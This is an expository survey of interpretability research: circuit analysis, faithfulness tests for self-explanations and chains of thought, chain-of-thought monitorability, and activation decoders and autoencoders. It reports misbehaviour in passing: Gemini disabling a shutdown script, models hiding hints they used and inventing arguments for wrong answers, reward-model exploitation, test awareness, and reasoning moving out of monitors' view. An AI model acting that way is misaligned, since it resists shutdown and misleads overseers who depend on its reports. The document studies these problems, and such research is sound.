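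Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis with the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 50 questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question:

1. They scored every neuron by its contribution to the sum of the five highest logits and kept those that contributed at least 0.5 percent, which left 257.
2. They looked up existing descriptions of these neurons, which a language model had written.
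3. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".
4. They multiplied the activations of each group by a chosen number and checked how the answer changed.

With the "Texas" group suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but that of another state. This would be expected if the model first works out the state and then looks up its capital, but not if it links Dallas directly to Austin. Steering changed the top answer for every group except "state". Scaling the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group up or down could change the top answer in most of the examples from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

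For this question, the explanation gives more detail than a score for the word "Dallas" could, because it identifies an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. But Arora and colleagues chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, and also chose the steering strength for each group. The other 234 neurons contributed too, and the model may have a direct route from Dallas to Austin as well as the two-step one.

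### Several circuits for one behaviour

Duplicate routes through a network are a general problem for ablation tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a small network. The input is 0 or 1, two units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If B is set to 0, A alone still gives the right output for both inputs, so A passes as a complete circuit. B alone also passes, and so does the pair. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are the same size.

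Other interventions do distinguish the possible circuits. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1. A circuit with only B would predict 0, so this result rules it out, and the opposite test rules out A alone. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. It is obvious which interventions to try in this network, but nobody knows in advance which to try in a language model with many overlapping routes.

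Language models contain such backups, and the paper cites work on this "hydra effect". It also cites an exhaustive study of toy networks that found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even in random networks. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence, with its uncertainty, instead of picking one. It also recommends routine comparisons that require no retraining, using altered networks such as one with a single block reset to random weights.

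One reply is that better methods will solve these problems. The paper answers that many proposed improvements, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are statistical controls that researchers have introduced case by case. Another reply is that a network really does implement one particular algorithm, but even if it does, the evidence still has to distinguish that algorithm from its rivals. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them, and the choice of the 23 neurons in the Dallas circuit was perhaps partly exploratory.

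### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda (2025) explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. It uses complicated methods only if simple ones fail.

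Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how well they reconstructed activations using few active learned features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this way of judging progress a mistake, because nobody knew what a lower but still substantial error meant in practice. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that probes built on learned features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has learned facts about. The team found that building a dataset works better when researchers already know which concept they want to study.

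Reactions to the post were mixed. One reader objected that demanding a practical payoff in advance steers researchers away from fundamental discoveries, since nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics. Another had doubted the ambitious programme for years and thought the outcome was foreseeable. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that understanding a model and improving a benchmark are separate goals, and that pursuing benchmark gains crowds out understanding. If researchers judge methods that look inside a model only by whether they outperform methods that don't, they will keep the methods that perform best, whether or not those methods have taught them anything.

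The post partly anticipates these objections. It supports some researchers continuing to pursue basic science, and argues that proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one test, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it. This seems a fair answer for understanding that leads to testable predictions. The circuit for the Dallas question provides this kind of understanding, since it led to a correct prediction of what suppressing "Texas" would do.

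In the team's example of starting simple, which involved no neurons, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown had priority. When they specified in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model complied every time.

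## Self-explanations and whether they are faithful

The DeepMind team tested Gemini's explanations by changing its prompt, but few people who ask a model to explain itself run such a test. They get a fluent explanation within seconds and cannot tell from its wording whether it gives the real reason for the model's answer.

### Forms of self-explanation

A model that labels "The film was not bad" as positive can explain the label in at least four ways:

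- Highlighted words: it lists "not" and "bad" as the words that decided the label.
- A free-text reason: it writes that "not bad" is a common understatement for approval.
- A counterfactual: it writes "The film was bad" as a small edit that would have changed its label.
- A chain of thought: before giving any label, it writes that "bad" is negative, that "not" reverses it, and that the review is therefore mildly favourable.

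Highlighted words are the easiest to test, because researchers can delete them and measure the effect, as they do with attribution scores. Free text can explain how "not" and "bad" work together, which a list of words can't, but it is much harder to test because it can also cite things that aren't in the input, such as reviewers' habits. A counterfactual is a prediction about the model, so anyone can check it by running the model on the edited sentence.

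### Reasons written before and after the answer

When a model labels a review and then gives a reason, the reason is a new prediction, made from a prompt that contains both the review and the label. A person could write a sensible justification for "positive" without knowing how the model chose it, and training has made the model good at writing such justifications. If someone changed the label in the conversation to "negative" before asking for a reason, the model might justify that label just as fluently.

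*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to be introspective. This claim is slightly too strong for transformers. Their attention heads can read the vectors at earlier positions, including the one from which the model predicted the label, so some information about the decision is still available when the model writes its explanation. Experiments on introspection directly test whether the model uses that information.

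A chain of thought is different because the model can use it to work out the answer. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and it then only has to add two numbers that are already in its input. If a researcher changes 340 to 350 and the answer changes from 408 to 418, the model was using the written step, but if the answer stays at 408, the model got there some other way. Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023, cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them.

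*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the text correctly describes how the model produced the answer. A reason written after the answer can be faithful only in the explanatory sense, because it can't have caused the answer. Even when a chain of thought does cause the answer, it may leave out something else that affected it.

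### Tests that catch omissions

Researchers can test whether a model's explanations leave out causes by running the model on a question, adding something to the prompt and running it again. If the answer changes, the addition presumably caused the change, and an explanation of the new answer that doesn't mention the addition has left out a cause.

Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with cues that biased models towards a particular answer. A typical cue in later work of this kind is "My teacher believes the answer is A". According to Siegel and colleagues, the 2023 study found cases where explanations systematically misrepresented the real reasons for a prediction.

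In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted ordinary words into a model's input to see whether its explanations would mention them. One model had to decide how the sentence "A tall person in a suit" relates to a description of a man in a black suit. It answered "neutral", because the man might not be tall. When the researchers changed the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model correctly switched to "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which didn't mention the colour.

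The researchers tried up to four words at each of four random positions in every text, once with words from a trained editing model and once with random adjectives and adverbs. They tested four ways of training a model to predict and explain. These are the results for the least faithful of the four on each dataset:

| Task | Answers changed by an insertion | Of these, explanations without the inserted text | Share of all test items |
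|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 67% | 55% | 37% |
| Common-sense questions | 67% | 88% | 59% |
| Which sentence defies common sense? | 62% | 84% | 52% |

The figures in the last column would rise with a more thorough search for words, so they aren't overall rates of unfaithfulness. The inserted word may also have changed the prediction indirectly, by making the model rely on some other part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues assumed that this was rare but didn't check. They also used small models from before the era of chatbots. These models were trained to imitate explanations that people had written, and that training doesn't specifically reward a model for describing its own decisions.

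Their second test checks whether the stated reasons are sufficient. A model had labeled a pair of sentences about a crowd outside a building "neutral", with the explanation that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. When the researchers gave it only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it labeled the second as following from the first. On the task of finding the sentence that defies common sense, 23 to 40 percent of explanations failed a similar test.

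In April 2025, Anthropic tested planted cues on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Its researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. Others were statements that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25 percent of the time and R1's did so 39 percent of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1.

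The chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the test environments they mentioned the hint in less than 2 percent of cases. Instead, they often made up an argument for the wrong answer. For example, when asked what increases the risk of cancer and given a hint towards "fish", a model might argue at length that fish was correct.

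These percentages depend on how strictly one defines mentioning and using a hint. The setting also makes omission easy, because a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions were too easy to require a chain of thought, and that a model might be unable to leave out its real reasoning on harder tasks. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, develops this point. It recommends thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, and less as a narrative of how the model reached its answer. If so, a model's failure to mention a hint is weak evidence that the written steps of a long calculation are also unreliable. It is still good evidence against using the chain of thought as a complete list of influences.

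### Scoring mentions with Phi-CCT

A model can get a perfect score on the word-insertion test by repeating its entire input in every explanation. It will always mention the inserted word, but its explanations won't show which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues fix this by also counting insertions that didn't change the answer. Their measure, Phi-CCT (from "correlational counterfactual test"), is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

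Here are invented results for 100 insertions:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 30 | 10 |
| Did not change the answer | 20 | 40 |

The correlation multiplies the two cells where mention and influence agree, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

Phi-CCT = (30 × 40 − 10 × 20) / √(40 × 60 × 50 × 50) = 1,000 / 2,449 ≈ 0.41

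A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mention exactly the insertions that mattered, and a score of 0 would mean that mentions are uncorrelated with influence. The older test uses only the top row and gives 30/40, or 75 percent. A model that mentioned all 100 insertions would score 100 percent on the older test, but Phi-CCT could not measure a correlation because mentions would not vary.

A weakness of Phi-CCT is that it depends on how many insertions change the model's answer. The model in the table mentions 75 percent of the influential words and 33 percent of the others. If these rates stayed the same but only 40 of 1,000 insertions changed the answer, Phi-CCT would fall from 0.41 to 0.17. Such a low count is realistic, because random words rarely change a model's answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, F-AUROC, that uses only the two rates. With a single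 style of explanation, it is the average of the share of influential words mentioned and the share of other words left out. In the example, that is (0.75 + 0.67) / 2, or about 0.71, however rare the influential words are. A model that mentions influential words and other words at the same rate scores 0.5. Prompting for shorter and longer explanations adds further pairs of rates, so the measure doesn't penalise a model for being concise by default.

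Across 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, larger and more capable models scored higher on every measure. But Qwen2.5-72B still failed in some strange ways. In one case, it read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and had to decide whether it followed that the man was outdoors. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8 percent. When the researchers added the word "greyish" to describe the building, the model switched to "yes, this follows" with 93.8 percent. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and didn't mention the building's colour.

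Phi-CCT only checks whether the word appears in the explanation. A sentence that repeats "greyish" in passing would count as a mention, even if it did not indicate that the word had changed the answer.

### Predicting the model's next answer

An explanation can be useful without mentioning every influence, if it lets someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea:

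1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose another real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two attributes, such as age and type of chest pain.
3. Five language models predict how the first model will answer the second case. They see its first answer, and make one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
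4. The first model answers the second case, which shows who was right.

The score, called normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations have closed 30 percent of the gap to perfect prediction. A negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

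Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent across models. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The average gain varied by subject, from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 43 percent on diabetes. Better explanations couldn't close all of the remaining gap, because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of only 78 percent, compared with 36 percent using the model's explanations.

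Any plausible explanation might help with such predictions, whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain shrank in every family:

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
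| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. Some models could have got this information from their own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models don't write one and still had a small advantage. The difference also has a more modest interpretation. If a model has learned to associate age strongly with heart disease, that association will affect both its diagnoses and its explanations of them. Its explanations would then predict its behaviour better than another model's would, even if it hadn't examined its own decisions. The table shows that about nine-tenths of the gain came from information that another capable model could supply.

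Some explanations are much worse than the averages suggest. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the model's next answer wrong after reading it. This happened in 5 to 15 percent of cases, with the highest rates in very small models and 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, which again killed the men, although its stated principle implied that it would continue straight. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

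The wider results don't support the idea that models conceal their social biases. In a task about predicting people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race and age made no difference. The models seem to have had trouble explaining how they weighed the most relevant facts. None of these models had an obvious incentive to mislead, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for one that did.

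### People gain confidence faster than accuracy

The predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit less from the same explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

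Explanations helped when they contained a rule that also applied to the second question. For example, one participant used the explanation that school lunch programmes cover eligible pupils to work out how GPT-4 would answer about pupils in general. The explanations didn't help when the second question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes they misled participants, one of whom abandoned a correct guess because of a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the next answer.

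Language models in the same study gained far more from explanations than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, averaged over explanations from three models. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time. A high simulatability gain with language models as predictors is therefore poor evidence that users will understand a system better. The rise in people's confidence is a practical problem, because users who feel much surer but are hardly more accurate will rely on the model when they should not.

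### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models classify film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to change its own label, and classified the edited text. The edited text, or counterfactual, counted as faithful if the label changed.

Larger models succeeded in flipping the label much more often. The correlation between model size and the rate of flipped labels was 0.87, and each doubling in size raised that rate by about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made more of their edits in the passages that people had marked as evidence for the label.

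The results also depended on the prompt. When one prompt had the model first identify the words behind its prediction and then edit them, the edits were smaller and agreed better with the human markings, but fewer of them flipped the label. The explanations were therefore more plausible but less faithful. Keeping the original classification in the same conversation gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 comparisons.

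However, flipping the label is a fairly weak test of faithfulness. A model can turn a positive review into a negative one just by knowing what negative reviews look like. Writing "The film was terrible" would flip the label from almost any sentiment classifier, so success is little evidence that the model knows which words it relied on. The size trend may therefore mostly reflect that larger models are better at classifying and editing text.

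### Training for faithful explanations

Developers usually reward models for good answers, which alone seems to do little to make their explanations faithful. When Anthropic trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems that should have made it rely more on its chain of thought, Claude at first mentioned planted hints substantially more often, but the rate then levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

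*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) rewards models directly for faithful explanations. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If inserting "secretly" before "stayed late" changes the answer to Jordan wanting to take credit, the explanation should mention the secrecy. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so always mentioning the word or never mentioning it gets an average reward of 0.5.

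For random inserted words, reinforcement learning with this reward raised Phi-CCT from near zero to 0.54 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 in Qwen3-8B. The improvement carried over to new datasets, but much less to new kinds of influence. Llama, trained only on random words, reached 0.18 when the insertion was a remark about someone's preferred answer, while Qwen showed no transfer. For models trained on those remarks, the paper reports scores of 0.664 and 0.607, but it gives the same two figures for a different experiment, so one pair may be a mistake.

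That other experiment used supervised training to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. On random words, their answers reached correlations of about 0.55 with the truth. Yet the same models often wrote in their explanations that the word had no effect, so detecting an influence and mentioning it unprompted are evidently separate skills.

Cheah and colleagues also point out that they labelled which insertions were influential only once, before training, and didn't update the labels as the model changed. The score may therefore have risen partly because the model's decisions drifted towards the old labels. Training also made the explanations shorter, which avoids false mentions but gives readers less information.

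### Comparing explanations with the model's internals

All these tests treat the model as a black box. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, look inside it instead:

1. Another language model extracts the concepts that the explanation presents as important.
2. An interpretability method checks whether each concept is present in the relevant part of the network, or whether it affects the output.
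3. The faithfulness score is the share of the extracted concepts that pass this check.

They first applied this to two-step questions like the one about Dallas. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. If the model names Bergman in its explanation, the researchers search for Bergman in the vectors at the end of the film's title. They use Patchscopes, a method that has a language model put a vector's content into words.

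When the answer was correct, the intermediate name in the explanation was also found inside the model in 48 percent of cases for Gemma-2-2B, 61 percent for the 9B version and 69 percent for the 27B version. These models answered only 7 to 22 percent of the questions correctly, so these percentages cover a small and probably easier subset of the questions. When the answer was wrong, the figures were 58, 55 and 60 percent, in the same order, so the smallest model's explanations matched its internals more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

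If Bergman's name doesn't turn up, the model may have taken a shortcut from *Persona* to Sweden and added Bergman afterwards, or Patchscopes may have failed to read the vector. Even if the name does turn up, the model may have represented Bergman without using that information. Bhan and colleagues' framework allows for interventions that would settle this, but the two-step test doesn't include them. NeuroFaith also can't catch omissions, because it starts from the concepts in the explanation, so a model that mentioned Bergman but left out a planted hint would get full marks.

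### Do such tests suit language models?

*From Plausible to Actionable* doubts that tests based on changing the input can measure the faithfulness of self-explanations. It gives three reasons, each of which challenges an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020. Language models can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same prompt, so a single run proves little. They are sensitive to trivial changes such as a missing comma, so two inputs that look similar to a person may not be similar for the model. Removing words is also a poor test of their importance if the model can answer from general knowledge or refuses to respond to the odd-looking text that results.

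Researchers can deal with the first problem by running the model several times, as Mayne and colleagues did to estimate the best possible score. The third problem partly supports the tests because, as the paper itself concedes, a model's explanation looks doubtful if it attributes the answer to certain words and the model gives the same answer without them.

The second reason is the most serious. In the "greyish" building example, if almost any extra adjective in that position would have flipped the answer, the colour wasn't a reason in any useful sense, and an honest explanation would be that a small change in wording could switch the model's answer. If only "greyish" had this effect, the explanation should have mentioned it. Inserting a dozen other adjectives in the same place would distinguish the two cases, but the standard tests don't do this. Mayne and colleagues partly avoid the problem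 by using real cases that differ in meaningful ways.

The paper proposes judging self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. A doctor, for example, could treat a model's reasons as arguments for and against a diagnosis and check them against the patient's records. This works where the arguments can be checked independently. An explanation still needs to be faithful when someone wants to know why the model decided as it did, and the paper accepts that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

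### Newer models write down less of their reasoning

A chain of thought is most informative when the model can't reach the answer without it. By late 2026, several signs suggested that this was true less often than before. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

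In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) presented an OpenAI team's results on two indirect measures. The first, how well models reason without a chain of thought, improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text, and also with some changes in architecture. The second, how far a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought, can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. The team considers both measures imperfect but expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence linking better text prediction to better reasoning without a chain of thought, and calls on all leading developers to publish their figures.

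The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before their release. In December, its researchers reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

A shorter chain of thought can be as faithful as a longer one, since every step in it may be accurate. But if a model does more of its computation before it starts writing, a reader who checks every written step checks a smaller part of the decision. The 25 and 39 percent that Anthropic measured in 2025 came from models that wrote out their reasoning at length, so those figures may not apply to models that don't.

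## Models that report on activations, their own or another's

When a model writes down less of its reasoning, more of the explanation has to come from its activations. Several groups have trained language models to translate activations into text. Others ask a model without this training what it can detect in its own activations.

### Decoders that answer questions

*LatentQA* (Pan et al., 2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations. No labelled activations existed, so Pan and colleagues created them by instructing a model to take on a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and saving its activations during a conversation. They then trained a second model, the decoder, to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations alone.

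Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples. Besides Pan and colleagues' questions, these included yes-or-no questions about texts and exercises in predicting the words before or after an activation. Asking an oracle about a film review takes four steps:

1. Run the review through the target model and save the activations from one layer.
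2. Give the oracle a question, such as "Is this positive sentiment?", preceded by one placeholder token for each saved activation.
3. After the oracle's second layer, rescale each saved activation to the length of the vector at its placeholder, and add the two.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

Suppose the saved activation is (3, 4), with length 5, and the placeholder's vector is (0, 10), with length 10. Rescaling the activation to length 10 gives (6, 8), and adding it to the placeholder's vector gives (6, 18).

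Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. They also fine-tuned models on invented biographies and saved activations from the prompt "My name is" followed by a person's name. Oracles for open models correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14 percent of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35 percent of the time. The prompt did not contain these answers, so the oracles must have got some information from the activations. But the oracles were often wrong, and their answers did not indicate uncertainty.

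In ordinary use, the answer is usually in the input text. An oracle could reconstruct "The film was not bad" from the activations and classify its sentiment itself, correctly answering "positive" even if the target model had ignored "not". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model given only the input text matched or beat such decoders on a common set of tests. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a reason why oracles are hard to evaluate.

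### Natural language autoencoders

A question can also suggest its own answer. If someone asks an oracle whether a model took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle may say yes because it sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by asking nothing specific. Their method uses two models that start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training works as follows:

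1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many pieces of text. The verbalizer learns to write each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of a new activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into an activation, and the squared distance from the original is the error.
4. Reinforcement learning makes low-error descriptions more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the style learned in step 1.
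5. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, and the process repeats from step 2.

The quality measure compares the error with that of always predicting the average activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average error / average error when always predicting the mean)

For invented errors of 0.15 and 0.50, the result is 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

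The descriptions also became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a set of classification questions, the accuracy of a grader that saw only the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent, so most of the ability on this test came from learning to summarise text.

### Audits of Claude

Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, as if it were the user's real language. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later confirmed this by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

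In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that answer. An attribution graph supported this account.

The researchers also edited descriptions to test the effect. When Claude was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited the rest to match. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to Claude's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

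The best-known results concern whether Claude represents a situation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of this in 16 percent of responses in a test of destructive coding, although Claude never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26 percent for a set of programming problems and under 1 percent for real conversations. A response counted if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned being tested. Under this rule, if only 0.5 percent of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, about 22 percent of responses would count. The low figure for real conversations suggests that such mistakes are much rarer there. Steering Claude towards or away from "this is a test" also moved the measure in the expected direction.

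In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but doubt that it must be a belief about being tested. A state that represents artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes in the same way.

Anthropic also ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored the model's answers. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor with an autoencoder discovered this motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with under 3 percent using other tools. The method is too slow to apply to everything a model writes, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation.

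### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

Suppose the verbalizer describes an activation with "This is a mildly favourable film review. It was written in 1994." If the reconstructor produces the same activation when the date is changed to 1987, both descriptions have the same error and receive the same reward, so training does not favour the true date.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether reconstruction depends on the specific claims in a description, using a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and changing 1,517 claims one at a time. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction, but only about 2 percent of the changes noticeably lowered the score. The share of claims that reflect the activation is probably higher than that, because a similar test often missed a topic that the activation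 was known to contain. Paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect on reconstruction, while masking their content words made it much worse, so reconstruction seems to depend on the gist.

A false claim can improve the reconstruction. If the verbalizer always writes "Paris" when the text is about Rome, the reconstructor can learn that "Paris" means Rome. Dingeto found private codes like this in all five standard training runs on artificial texts. Most of the coded claims no longer affected the reconstruction when it was done by a reconstructor that had never seen that verbalizer's descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own descriptions, since translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction. But a French translation would still say "Paris", so this test would not detect a code that swaps names.

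A true statement about an activation can also go unrewarded. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Learning that it is horizontal rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the best single guess doesn't improve.

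Lek and colleagues also checked descriptions from four published autoencoders against the source texts. For each autoencoder, over 75 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. But given only the descriptions, another model could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. An unsupported claim can still be true of the activation, which may represent a guess about what comes next. However, one description gave three different invented names for a man whose real name was in the text. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims.

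Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a detail more if it recurs at several tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by briefly rewarding statements that another model could verify. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

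Their study also partly answers the objection that descriptions only repeat the text. They asked Qwen3-8B about the native language of an essay's author, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. With almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself.

### Predicting ordinary behaviour

A true description of an activation, like a true label for a neuron, may not show how it affects the output. If a model makes a mistake and one of its activations is correctly described as "The text is about parameter names", the parameter names didn't necessarily cause the mistake.

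Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools that read activations help answer such causal questions. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Their pipeline collected many such cases from real conversations. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

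A predictor did no better with oracles, autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than it did by reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but they stated a causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that affected the behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they asked whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improved design helped, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

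This is the most relevant evidence for explaining an everyday output, and it is discouraging. The tools were more useful in audits, where the aim was to find something nobody had thought to ask about.

### Concept injection

A model's statements about its own activations are hard to check because nobody knows what the activations contain. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by putting something known into them:

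1. Record Claude's activations as it is about to answer "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a pattern for "dust".
2. Tell Claude that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the pattern to one layer, beginning just before the question.
4. Count the report as correct if Claude says it detects a thought and names the right concept, provided that it reports the detection before mentioning the word.

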